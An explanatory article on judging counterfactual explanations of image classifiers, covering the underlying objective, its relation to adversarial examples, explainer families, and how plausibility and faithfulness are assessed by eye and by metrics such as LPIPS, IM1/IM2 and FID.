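# Judging counterfactual explanations of image classifiers by eye and by metric

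## What is a counterfactual image, and what should it explain?

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a copy of an image, altered so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. For example, a neural network trained to name digits labels a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale digit images, as 7. When a short curved stroke is added to close the top of the figure, the same network labels it 9. Comparing the two images explains only this one decision, by showing what would have had to be different for the network to output 9.

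The redrawn digit is the *counterfactual image*, and the network whose decision needs explaining is the *explained classifier*. The 9 is the *target class*, which the person asking for the explanation usually chooses. The *explainer* is the procedure that produces the counterfactual image, including any generative model (a network trained to produce images) that it uses. The explainer and the explained classifier are often separate networks, so an odd feature in the image may come from either of them.

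Many other explanation methods produce heat maps, which highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to a prediction. A heat map over the 7 can mark the gap where the loop would close, but it does not show the missing stroke.

### The objective

The standard formulation comes from a paper about law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted an explanation that an institution could give to the person affected by an automated decision without disclosing the workings of its algorithm. Their example is a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. An ideal explanation of this kind changes the input as little as possible. To find one, they solve

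$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the desired output, and f is the classifier, whose weights w were fitted to data in training and stay fixed while the search adjusts x′. The first term is a prediction loss, which falls to zero when the classifier gives the desired output. The second is a distance, which grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is tiny, the distance dominates and the best answer is the original 7. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve for x′, increase λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. They also start the search from several random points, because different starts can lead to different solutions, and a person may learn more from several counterfactuals than from one.

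Their experiments used tabular data, but one of them showed a problem that also applies to images. On a data set of law students, with squared Euclidean distance as d, the search returned students whose race, a variable that could only be 0 or 1, was 0.3 or −0.4. This can happen because the objective favors inputs that are near the original and get the desired output, without requiring that those inputs could exist.

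### Why the same objective admits adversarial examples

This gap matters far more with images. Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had posed almost the same problem for a different purpose in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that the classifier assigns x + r to l, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. In practice they minimised the size of r, multiplied by a weight, plus a classification loss. Wachter uses the same two terms but puts the weight on the loss. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, Szegedy and colleagues found a change that a person could hardly see. A well-known image network labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", though the photographs looked unchanged. Such inputs are called *adversarial examples*: the classifier gets them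 wrong although a person would say the true class has not changed. Networks still have them, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies them.

So a search that starts from the 7 and aims for a 9 can either close the loop or spread faint grey specks over the image, leaving a figure that anyone would read as a 7 but that still gets the output 9. The specks usually move the image a shorter distance. Freiesleben (2020) gives a reason in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and real digits fill only a tiny part of it, but the classifier must give every point one of ten labels. Real images of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest point with a different label is very probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's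 labels for such points are unreliable.

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but they see two differences. Adversarial research used unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many variables, and its images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. They note that other researchers had fooled networks by changing a single pixel, so the changes can be sparse, and had printed adversarial images and photographed them, so the images can exist in the real world. They argue that the mathematics is identical and the difference lies in what the inputs mean. A borrower understands "income" as a concept, unlike the brightness of pixel 412.

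The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by what researchers want from the result. Freiesleben objects that aims vary from user to user and so cannot serve as a definition. He proposes misclassification as the main criterion. An adversarial example must be misclassified, since otherwise it would not be an attack, but a counterfactual may be classified correctly and often should be. A classifier that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, yet one could still ask for the nearest image that it labels 9. This argument seems decisive against treating the two as the same thing, although some inputs fit both descriptions. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which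 popular methods from the two fields are equivalent.

Misclassification is also a workable criterion for images, because people can usually say what a picture shows. But it can't be applied to a half-closed 7 that reasonable people would read as different digits.

Researchers therefore also require *plausibility*, which the 2017 objective does not include. A plausible counterfactual image is one that could be a real image of the target class, although researchers define and measure plausibility in several narrower ways. Wachter and colleagues themselves wrote that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for natural images until researchers could better characterise the space of such images. Much of the work on explainers since then has gone into approximating that space.

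### Families of explainers

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, arrange explainers along a spectrum. Methods at one end follow gradients in pixel space and make small, less realistic changes. Methods at the other end are built on generative models and make larger, more realistic changes.

The simplest explainer applies Wachter's objective directly to pixels. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. On an ordinary network this tends to produce specks. Adversarially robust classifiers are trained to resist such perturbations, and raising the target-class score of one does produce recognisable features of the class, according to Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). But robust classifiers are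 less accurate, the images can contain artefacts, and the method doesn't help someone whose classifier is not robust.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. One trained on digits reconstructs digits well and other images badly, so an explainer can add the reconstruction error to its loss to penalise images unlike the training data. This penalty is not enough to make an altered image look like its new class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) shows a 5 that such a method altered until the classifier labelled it a 3, though it still looks like a 5. The autoencoder had learned what digits in general look like, and a slightly damaged 5 still fits that pattern. The paper therefore defines a *prototype* for each class, the average code of the nearest training images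 that the classifier puts in that class, and adds a loss term that pulls the altered image's code towards the nearest prototype of another class. With that term, the paper's second example became a legible 6, though more pixels changed. The improvement may be modest, since Hvilshøj and colleagues found that images from this method mostly looked no better than those from plain pixel gradients.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a vector of numbers into an image, and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training against this second network improves the generator's images. An explainer can search among the generator's input vectors instead of among pixels, so that every candidate is an image the generator can produce, which rules out most specks. Augustin and colleagues say that an explainer built on StyleGAN2, a GAN,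 gives impressive results on small sets of similar classes such as bird species. They add that its users must retrain the GAN for each new classifier, and that its developers did not show it working on ImageNet, a photograph collection with hundreds of classes. They also warn about GANs that receive the class label as an input. Such a generator has its own information about what a 9 looks like, and the picture may show that instead of what the explained classifier responds to.

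A classifier can guide a diffusion model to produce counterfactual images. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds random noise to an image step by step. At each denoising step, the model produces a slightly cleaner image, and the explainer shifts that image to raise the explained classifier's score for the target class. Augustin and colleagues also pull the image back towards the original. They start from an image only halfway to pure noise, so that its coarse layout survives while the details can change. Because an ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, they give it the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image.

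With a non-robust classifier, even this produced changes that resembled adversarial examples. The method therefore adds a second, robust classifier as a helper and follows its gradient, rotated where necessary to lie within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's own. Each step still follows a direction that raises the explained classifier's score, but part of the visible change now comes from the helper. More recent work in this line includes *LeapFactual* (2025), which uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion; *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), which works through concepts; and *CLEAR* (2026), which confines its edits to the regions relevant to the target class.

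### Validity and closeness

Two properties follow directly from the objective. *Validity* belongs to the prediction loss: a counterfactual image is valid if the explained classifier assigns it to the target class. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, average it over a set of images X:

$$TA=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}\big[f(c(x))=y_t\big]$$

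Here c(x) is the explainer's output for image x, y_t is the target class, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call the average "target accuracy"; others call it the "flip rate". Hvilshøj and colleagues describe their version as the share of images that reach the target class, but their printed formula counts any change of class. The formula therefore includes a 7 that should have become a 9 but became a 1, which the description excludes.

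The same explainer can score very differently on different classifiers. Väth and colleagues ran one diffusion set-up, with the robust helper, on ImageNet photographs and similar target classes. Target accuracy was 0.99 for AlexNet, an early image network, 0.84 for a robust network and 0.45 for a network called SimCLR. But high target accuracy does not make an image a good explanation, since Szegedy's adversarial examples also reach the target label.

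*Closeness* belongs to the distance term. It matters for more than economy. If the explainer closes the loop of the 7 and also thickens the whole figure, a viewer may conclude that thickness counted, when the loop alone would have changed the label. The two usual pixel distances are

$$L_1=\sum_i|x_i-x'_i|,\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

and they can disagree about which change is smaller. Suppose that closing the loop turns twenty pixels from black (0) to white (1). Then L1 is 20 and L2 is about 4.5. Now suppose instead that all 784 pixels shift by 0.05, which is close to the average distortion that defeated one of Szegedy's small MNIST networks. L1 is 39.2, but L2 is only 1.4. Under L2 the invisible change is about three times closer than the stroke, and under L1 the stroke wins. This is the reason for Wachter's preference for L1, which favours changes to few variables. It is only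 a preference for sparsity, though, and the single-pixel attacks satisfy it perfectly.

Both distances treat each pixel as independent of its neighbours, while people see edges, textures and shapes. A slight blur changes the look of a photograph a good deal and its L2 distance very little. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed a replacement, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS):

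$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\|_2^2$$

Both images pass through a trained network. At each layer l and position (h, w), the metric weights the channels of the two images' normalised activations ŷ by w_l and squares the difference. It then averages over the H_l × W_l positions in each layer and sums over the layers. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements.

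To test distances of this kind, people viewed a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. L2 agreed with their choices 63.2% of the time, and distances from three trained networks, before any fitting, agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly half of the gap between L2 and human agreement. That is a real gain, but the patches were 64 by 64 pixels with blur, noise and similar distortions, and people did not judge how far a 7 is from a 9. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) also disputes that the metric needs a deep network, and offers a simpler distance based on linear prediction.

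### Looking right and telling the truth

An explainer may turn a 7 into a convincing 9 that is valid and close to the original, but this image may not show why the classifier labelled the original a 7. Hvilshøj and colleagues use a data set, FakeMNIST, on which this can happen. Its digits carry random labels, and a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner is coloured according to the label. A classifier that does well on this data must rely on the strip, because the shape of the digit carries no information about the label. A faithful counterfactual image therefore recolours the strip and leaves the 7 alone, which looks like a failure to the viewer. An image that also closes the loop of the 9 is valid and looks right, but it misleads the viewer about which change affected the classification.

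The specks pose the reverse problem, because they make a poor 9 but the classifier does respond to them. Freiesleben cites one explanation of adversarial examples, which is that such patterns are useful regularities in the training data that people don't use. If that is right, a search that suppresses the specks to get a better picture also hides part of what the classifier relies on.

Whether a counterfactual image looks right is thus a separate question from its *faithfulness*, meaning whether it is accurate about the classifier. A person can partly judge the image's appearance by looking, but judging its faithfulness takes evidence about the classifier that the image alone does not contain.

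## How are counterfactual images judged by eye?

A paper that proposes an explainer usually shows, for each example, the original image, the counterfactual image and a *difference map*, which marks the pixels that changed. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) use this layout in *DocVCE* for scanned business documents. Their classifiers sort scans by type, such as letter, memorandum or scientific article, and their explainer redraws a page until the classifier assigns it a different type. In one example, the original is a memorandum, and the counterfactual image lacks the header with the names of sender and recipient. The difference map highlights the altered regions, so a reader can see within seconds that the header mattered.

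Figures of photographs often include the classifier's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 for each class, as Augustin and colleagues' do. Their classifier gives one photograph 1.00 for "cheetah". The copy altered by their own explainer gets 0.96 for "leopard", but the copy from a rival method, Blended Diffusion, gets only 0.39, which they count as a failure. The starting confidence matters too. A photograph of mashed potato gets only 0.25 for its own class before it is altered, so the classifier was already unsure.

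### Reading a difference map

A simple difference map takes the absolute change at each pixel i and scales it for display:

$$m_i=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{s}\right)$$

Here 0 appears as black and 1 as white, so s is the smallest change that appears fully white. The choice of s can alter what a viewer concludes. For example, the handwritten 7 could be altered by a stroke that changes twenty pixels by 1, or by faint specks that change every pixel by 0.05. If s is 1, the stroke appears white and the specks appear at 5% brightness, which looks black. Many plotting programs set s to the largest change in each image. The map of the specks alone is then entirely white, although the original and altered digits look the same. If one image contains both the stroke and the specks, the largest change is about 1 and the specks look black again.

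Two maps are therefore comparable only if they use the same s, and readers need to know its value. Saifullah and colleagues do not state the scale of their maps. Absolute differences also discard the sign, so an added signature and an erased one look alike. Text shifted by one pixel lights up along the edge of every letter, although its content is the same.

### What an inspector checks

An inspector first checks whether the new image looks like its target class. People can do this quickly for familiar things, and it catches the most obvious failures. When Augustin and colleagues ran their explainer on an ordinary network without the robust helper, the network classified an altered picture of a ladybird as a "weevil" with confidence 0.99, though the picture had hardly changed. It still clearly shows a ladybird, and the change is too faint to show what the classifier responded to. Closely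 related classes are harder to judge. ImageNet has separate classes for the king snake and the night snake, and most viewers would have to rely on the caption to know which one they were looking at. Covering the caption and asking them to name the animal would be a fairer test.

The rest of the subject should stay as it was. In the mashed potato example, Augustin and colleagues' explainer keeps the bowl and replaces only its contents with guacamole or carbonara, but Blended Diffusion turned a dingo into a wolf that no longer resembled the original photograph. Viewers easily notice changes this large, but they can miss a small change in texture or opacity, especially when comparing two pictures side by side, because they have to remember one while looking at the other. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*,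 describe a classifier that learned to use a watermark in the corner of face photographs, which was usually bolder when the person was smiling. A counterfactual image that only faded the mark would explain this classifier accurately. A difference map helps most in a case like this, because a viewer watching the mouth could easily think that nothing had changed.

Artefacts are traces left by the explainer, such as smears or impossible colours. Saifullah and colleagues noticed that a ready-made autoencoder sometimes left coloured marks on grey scans, so they trained it further on 11 million document images to prevent this. Coloured marks on a grey page are easy to spot, but faint noise is harder to see, especially in a small picture. Augustin and colleagues ask their readers to zoom in to see the artefacts of one rival method. The DocVCE pages measure 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves about four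 pixels per line on a page of sixty lines. At that size, an inspector can see a block of text but can hardly check that it still contains words.

Authors' visual judgements of artefacts can also conflict with automated scores. Saifullah and colleagues saw many artefacts in the images from LDCE, an earlier diffusion explainer, and fewer in those from S-LDCE, their own variant, which adds randomness during denoising. But on their largest data set, with a ResNet-50 classifier, LDCE had the better Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), at 7.73 against 8.98. FID compares the network features of two sets of images, and lower values are better.

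It is harder to judge whether the change stays within the relevant parts of the image. A viewer can see where a change is, but not whether the classifier needed it. When S-LDCE turned a letter into a memorandum, it altered the title, the header and the signature, and all three edits look reasonable. Saifullah and colleagues then ran a clean-up step, which completes the DocVCE method:

1. Divide the counterfactual image into four patches and put the original pixels back into one of them.
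2. Run the classifier again. If it still gives the target class and its confidence has moved by less than 0.1, keep the original pixels there.
3. Otherwise, restore the altered patch, divide it into four smaller ones and test those, down to 16 by 16 pixels.

Only the header edit remained in the letter after this step. Across 10,000 documents, with a ConvNeXt classifier, the step cut the average L1 distance from 7,034 to 1,739 and left the flip rate at 98.6%, while mean confidence fell from 99.8% to 93.5%. About three quarters of the pixel change had therefore been unnecessary for the new label, which nobody could have learned by looking at the images. In the letter, changing the header was enough to change the label, but changing the title alone might also have been enough.

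Other explainers change the image only inside a predetermined region. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) describes one such method. Its images pass this check by design, but whoever draws the region decides in advance where an explanation can lie.

Finally, the inspector tries to put the change into words. One DocVCE example turns a scientific article into a government tender, and its equations become paragraph headings. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that the classifier treats equations as a key feature of scientific articles. Such a description is useful because other people can test it, for instance by deleting equations from other articles. But viewers tend to describe the changes they can easily name. The font styles in this example also changed, and a description might leave out a slight shift in texture or contrast.

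In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) prefer changes that are easy to describe to the smallest possible ones. They argue that if a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", an explainer should clearly alter the mouth instead of making faint changes to unrelated pixels. They also prefer a low-quality image that correctly shows which feature the classifier uses to a polished image that doesn't. An inspector who rejects every low-quality image may therefore discard good explanations.

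### Who does the looking

Most of the judgements above come from the people who built the explainers. They can inspect images quickly and at little expense, and they know from experience how their method tends to fail. But they also know which images are theirs, want them to look good, and usually choose which ones to print.

Domain experts can notice changes in a counterfactual image that other people miss. Delzer and Bender mention networks that seemed to detect cancer in tissue images but relied on staining patterns specific to a scanner or laboratory. A pathologist might notice that a counterfactual image had changed the stain but not the cells, while most other people would see only pink tissue in both pictures. Väth and colleagues call expert judgement crucial, but add that it is subjective and does not scale to large image collections. At ten seconds per image, one expert would need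 more than 250 hours to look at all 92,400 images their experiments produced.

In a structured rating study, researchers recruit several people, ask all of them the same questions and count the answers. They can also hide which method made which image. The raters don't share the authors' stake in the result, but they can only answer the questions the researchers thought to ask.

### A rating study from 2022

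Augustin and colleagues ran such a study to compare three explainers on one robust classifier: their own diffusion method, an earlier method that follows gradients in pixel space, and Blended Diffusion. They drew images at random from the ImageNet test set and chose two target classes for each from the same broad category as the original. The participants were twenty unpaid volunteers who did research in machine learning or related areas, but none worked on visual counterfactuals or had seen the images before.

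Each screen showed the original and the three methods' images in random order. The raters could pick any number of images, or none, in answer to three questions:

- "Which images have meaningful features in the target class?"
- "Which images look realistic?"
- "Which images show subtle, yet understandable changes?"

The paper says the volunteers rated 44 counterfactuals, which probably means 44 screens with three images each, since 44 is not divisible by three. The percentages are the shares of images that raters judged to have each property.

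| Explainer | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues' diffusion method | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Pixel gradients | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

Augustin and colleagues' method had the highest average across the three questions, and they conclude that it did best overall. However, it came first on only one question, and raters found barely a third of its images realistic.

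Blended Diffusion led on realism because raters were asked only whether an image looked realistic, not whether it looked like a realistic example of the target class. When the target was to turn a siamang, a black gibbon, into a gorilla, the method left the photograph practically unchanged, so 80% of raters called the image realistic and only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla. The question about subtlety has a different fault. It combines two properties, so raters could not say that a change was subtle but incomprehensible.

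The comparison also depended on choices the authors made by eye. High-confidence settings of Blended Diffusion produced images far from the originals, so they picked a setting whose images looked closest to the originals on average while still showing the target class. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they write that they took the image with the highest confidence from six settings. These two procedures could give different images, and so different ratings.

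### What newer papers do

Several later papers use automated checks where this study used people. Väth and colleagues use a committee of other classifiers to classify each counterfactual image, and they describe this as a cheap but imperfect substitute for human assessment. Saifullah and colleagues combine their own reading of selected examples with automated scores on thousands of documents.

Bender and colleagues print selected examples and simulate the user with a program that has perfect knowledge of the task. The program receives the counterfactual images and proposes changes to the training data. They then retrain the classifier and measure the share of its earlier errors that disappear. On face photographs where a copyright tag was correlated with smiling, their explainer removed 69.6% of the errors, while three rivals removed between 3.0% and 37.8%. They argue that this score favors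 explanations that help repair the classifier over ones that merely match a user's expectations. But a simulated user with perfect knowledge may notice faint changes that a person would miss. Bender and colleagues warn that one rival often produced images that were hard to tell from the originals and could mislead a human viewer.

Researchers still run studies with people, and some of these studies have become more careful. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports ratings of 85 counterfactuals by 167 people recruited online. Each person rated twelve counterfactuals on five dimensions, using a four-point scale with an extra "I don't know" option, and answered attention checks at the end. Each counterfactual was therefore rated by about 24 people. The data were tables, though, with the changed entries highlighted, so the raters did not have to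 find the changes. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 participants edited bird photographs and watched the prediction and its explanation change, although the explanations were mock-ups. How people rate a classifier's explanations is a separate question from whether those explanations help them understand the classifier.

### Faults that nobody thought to measure

The best argument for looking at counterfactual images is that an inspector does not have to know in advance what might be wrong. When Augustin and colleagues set the target class to "tench", a freshwater fish, human faces and hands appeared in the images. Many of the training photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish, and the classifier had learned to associate the two. An earlier explainer had also revealed this association.

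They also found two new cases. Images with the target "bee" gained flowers instead of a bee, and images with the target "tiger cat" gained the face of a tiger. Both faults came from the training photographs. Flowers often take up much more of a bee photograph than the bee does, and the "tiger cat" class contained pictures of actual tigers, which have their own class. Measuring validity and closeness would not have revealed either fault, since an image with added flowers can reach the target label and stay close to the original. Researchers could write an automated test for flowers, but they would first need a reason to suspect that flowers were a problem.

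Bender and colleagues found something similar in a classifier for blond hair. Their explainer could change the label by altering the hair colour, but also by making the face look more male or female. Saifullah and colleagues found documents whose class changed only because an identification number had appeared or disappeared. This was less surprising, because an earlier study with heat maps had found the same dependence.

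A discovery like this needs further testing. For two of the three networks that produced flowers, Augustin and colleagues used the robust helper, which itself responds to flowers and may have added some of the petals. Pasting flowers into ordinary photographs and measuring each network's confidence in "bee" would show how much that network's own decisions depend on flowers.

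## What does plausibility mean, and how is it measured?

When researchers call a redrawn 9 plausible, they may mean any of four things:

- *Realism*: a person who sees the image takes it for a real one.
- *Probability*: images like it are common in the data as a whole.
- *Typicality*: it is an ordinary member of the target class, not a borderline one.
- *Reachability*: this particular original could have looked like that, or could come to.

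An image can have one of these properties and lack another. A 9 with a long curl on its tail looks like real handwriting, but it is improbable if none of the data's contributors wrote that way. The slightly damaged 5 that a classifier labelled 3 is fairly probable, because it lies close to real digits, but it is nothing like a typical 3. Van Looveren and Klaise give a similar example from tabular data, in which a model estimates a house's value at under £500,000 and adding only bedrooms raises the estimate above that. The altered house still resembles houses in general, but most houses in the higher price range also have more floor space.

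Faces show most clearly that a typical counterfactual may not be reachable. An explainer could turn a photograph of a seventy-year-old into an ordinary "young" face, but nobody can become younger. The 7 shows that a reachable counterfactual can also be atypical. Its writer could easily have closed the top with one straight stroke to make a 9, but few people write a 9 with a triangular top.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, similarly divide the literature into methods that equate plausibility with closeness to the original, with membership of the data distribution, or with resemblance to a prototype of the target class. They point out that most of these claims rest on intuition, since only about 7% of more than 100 counterfactual methods had been tested on users. Realism in particular needs human judges, and the automated measures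 below mostly approximate probability or typicality.

### From a definition to a number

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define a plausible counterfactual as a draw from the true distribution of the target class. This is a clear ideal, but nobody can tell from one image which distribution it came from. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, use a version that applies to single images. They add one condition to the search for the nearest image with the target label:

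$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x',x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')=y_t\ \text{ and }\ q_{y_t}(x')\ge\varepsilon$$

Here q is the probability density of real images in the target class y_t, and ε is the lowest density that still counts as plausible. This condition combines probability with typicality, because q covers only images of the target class. But nobody knows q for photographs or even for digits, and the definition doesn't specify how large ε should be. Every measure below replaces q with something researchers can compute.

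### Reconstruction by autoencoders

Van Looveren and Klaise proposed two scores, IM1 and IM2, based on the fact that an autoencoder reconstructs familiar images best. They train one autoencoder on the target class (AE_t), one on the original class (AE_o) and one on all classes (AE):

$$IM1=\frac{\|x'-AE_t(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-AE_o(x')\|_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad IM2=\frac{\|AE_t(x')-AE(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1+\epsilon}$$

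The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better, and an IM1 below 1 means the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the image better than the original-class one does. The damaged 5 got 1.81, because the autoencoder for 5s reconstructed it better than the one for 3s. The legible 6 that the prototype method made from another digit got 1.04.

That 6 shows that an IM1 of 1 is not a pass mark. Van Looveren and Klaise scored 1,500 counterfactual digits for each of six versions of their loss. The average IM1 was 1.56 with only the prediction and distance terms, 1.36 with a general autoencoder penalty added, and 1.16 with the prototype term added instead. The best version averaged 1.10. The ranking of the versions makes sense, but for all six, the autoencoder for the original class still reconstructed the counterfactuals better on average.

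IM1 approximates typicality, but only relative to the original class. Suppose the two reconstruction errors are 2 and 4 for a clean 9, and 40 and 80 for a scribble. Both images get an IM1 of 0.5, although neither autoencoder can reproduce the scribble. The score therefore doesn't measure how probable an image is. As a simple remedy, Hvilshøj and colleagues repeat a suggestion from earlier work to report the numerator and denominator separately.

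IM2 is meant to cover both typicality and probability, since a low score means that the target-class autoencoder and the general one reconstruct the image similarly. However, it compares the two reconstructions only with each other, not with the image. If both autoencoders turn a scribble into the same neat 9, IM2 is zero. Hvilshøj and colleagues cite a study in which IM2 failed to identify images from outside the training distribution.

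The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the images. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactual digits twice, first with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and then from 0 to 1, training new autoencoders each time. The IM2 of the prototype method rose from 0.0053 to 0.0194, and that of an explainer built on a generative model rose from 0.0017 to 0.0147. The generative explainer had the better (lower) score in each range, but a reader who took its 0.0147 from one paper and the prototype method's 0.0053 from another would conclude the opposite. IM2 scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same autoencoders and pixel range.

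### Distance to real examples

A more direct approach is to measure how far the counterfactual image lies from real images of the target class. One version uses the distance to the nearest such image. Altmeyer and colleagues object that the nearest image may itself be an outlier. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, with its misplaced photographs of tigers, shows how this could happen: an explainer that draws a tiger's face could land right beside one of them. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore average over a sample X_t of target-class images:

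$$\text{impl}(x')=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x\in X_t}\text{dist}(x',x)$$

Both approaches remain in use. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) averages over the target class in this way, while *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) averages over the q nearest training examples, whatever their class. The second formula therefore measures probability rather than typicality. The damaged 5 would score well on it because many real 5s are close to it.

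Averaging over the whole class also has a drawback, because it can rate a blend that matches no real image as more plausible than a real image. Suppose that two numbers describe each image, and that the target class contains four images at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The point in the middle, (0, 0), is at distance 1 from all four, so its implausibility is 1. The real image at (1, 0) is at distances 0, 2, 1.41 and 1.41, so its implausibility is higher, at 1.21. Similarly, a blurred average of many 9s can be rated more plausible than an actual 9. In the four-image example, the nearest-image version ranks the two points correctly, since the real image scores 0 and the blend scores 1.

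For images, Altmeyer and colleagues replace Euclidean distance with structural dissimilarity, which is low when two images have high structural similarity (SSIM). In its basic form, SSIM compares two small windows a and b at the same position in the two images:

$$SSIM(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The means μ measure brightness, the variances σ² measure contrast, and the covariance σ_ab is high when the same pattern of light and dark appears in both windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. This score is closer to what people see than a sum of pixel differences, so it captures a little of realism as well as typicality. But it still compares the images position by position, so a good 9 written three pixels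 to the left can get a low score.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID judges a whole set of images at once. A trained network, usually one called Inception, turns every image into a list of features. FID then compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of these features in two sets:

$$FID=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)-2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\big)$$

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the matrices are ordinary variances and the formula is easy to work through. If one set has mean 0 and variance 1, and the other has mean 1 and variance 4, then

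$$FID=(0-1)^2+1+4-2\sqrt{1\cdot 4}=1+1+4-4=2$$

Half of this comes from the difference in means and half from the difference in spread.

Suppose an explainer returns every input unchanged, and a researcher compares its outputs with the originals. The means are equal, so the first term is 0, and the covariances are equal, so the remaining terms cancel. The FID is therefore 0, the best possible score, even though no image has changed class. Hvilshøj and colleagues compare counterfactual images with the test images they came from, but they score only those that changed class. That rule excludes exact copies, but not copies with just enough specks to change the label, whose features may hardly differ from the originals'.

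The result therefore depends heavily on the *reference set*, the real images used for comparison. Sevellec and colleagues compute FID twice, against real images of the target class (target FID) and of the source class (source FID). They treat target FID as a measure of realism and source FID as a measure of closeness to the source.

Their explainer, CounterFlow, uses flow matching. Its network takes the current image, the source class and the target class, and outputs the direction in which each pixel should change. CounterFlow starts from the original image and follows these directions in 40 small steps. Sevellec and colleagues train the network on pairs of similar-looking images from different classes, teaching it to turn one into the other. An added loss term rewards steps that bring the image closer to the target label.

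They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and then retrained it without telling the network which classes it should move between:

| Version | Validity | Target FID | Source FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CounterFlow | 100% | 62.54 | 117.03 |
| Without class information | 8.6% | 121.72 | 83.24 |

The version without class information barely alters its inputs. Its FID is about 34 points better than the complete method's when measured against the source class, but almost twice as bad against the target class. Sevellec and colleagues warn that a low source FID is not evidence of quality when many images fail to change class. Even when the images do change class, a lower source FID is not always better. Real photographs of ships have an FID above 0 against photographs of frogs, so an explainer that turns frogs into convincing ships should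 not reach 0 either.

Target FID is the better proxy for plausibility. It approximates how typical the generated images are as a set and, through the network's features, some of their realism. But it compares only the means and covariances of those features, which describe a distribution only roughly. If a feature is always either −1 or 1 in the real images, equally often, it has mean 0 and variance 1. Generated images whose values form a bell curve with the same mean and variance get an FID of 0, although most of those values lie between −1 and 1, where no real image has a value.

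FID also cannot be used to judge a single image, because one image has no spread and therefore no meaningful covariance to compare. A set of 10,000 images can score well even if a few hundred are ruined. The score also doesn't depend on which output belongs to which input. An explainer that ignored its input and returned a random, realistic 9 every time would have an excellent target FID. Source FID does not solve this problem, because it compares the outputs with the source class in general. It would not reveal that an explainer had turned a red car into a blue truck and a blue car into a red truck.

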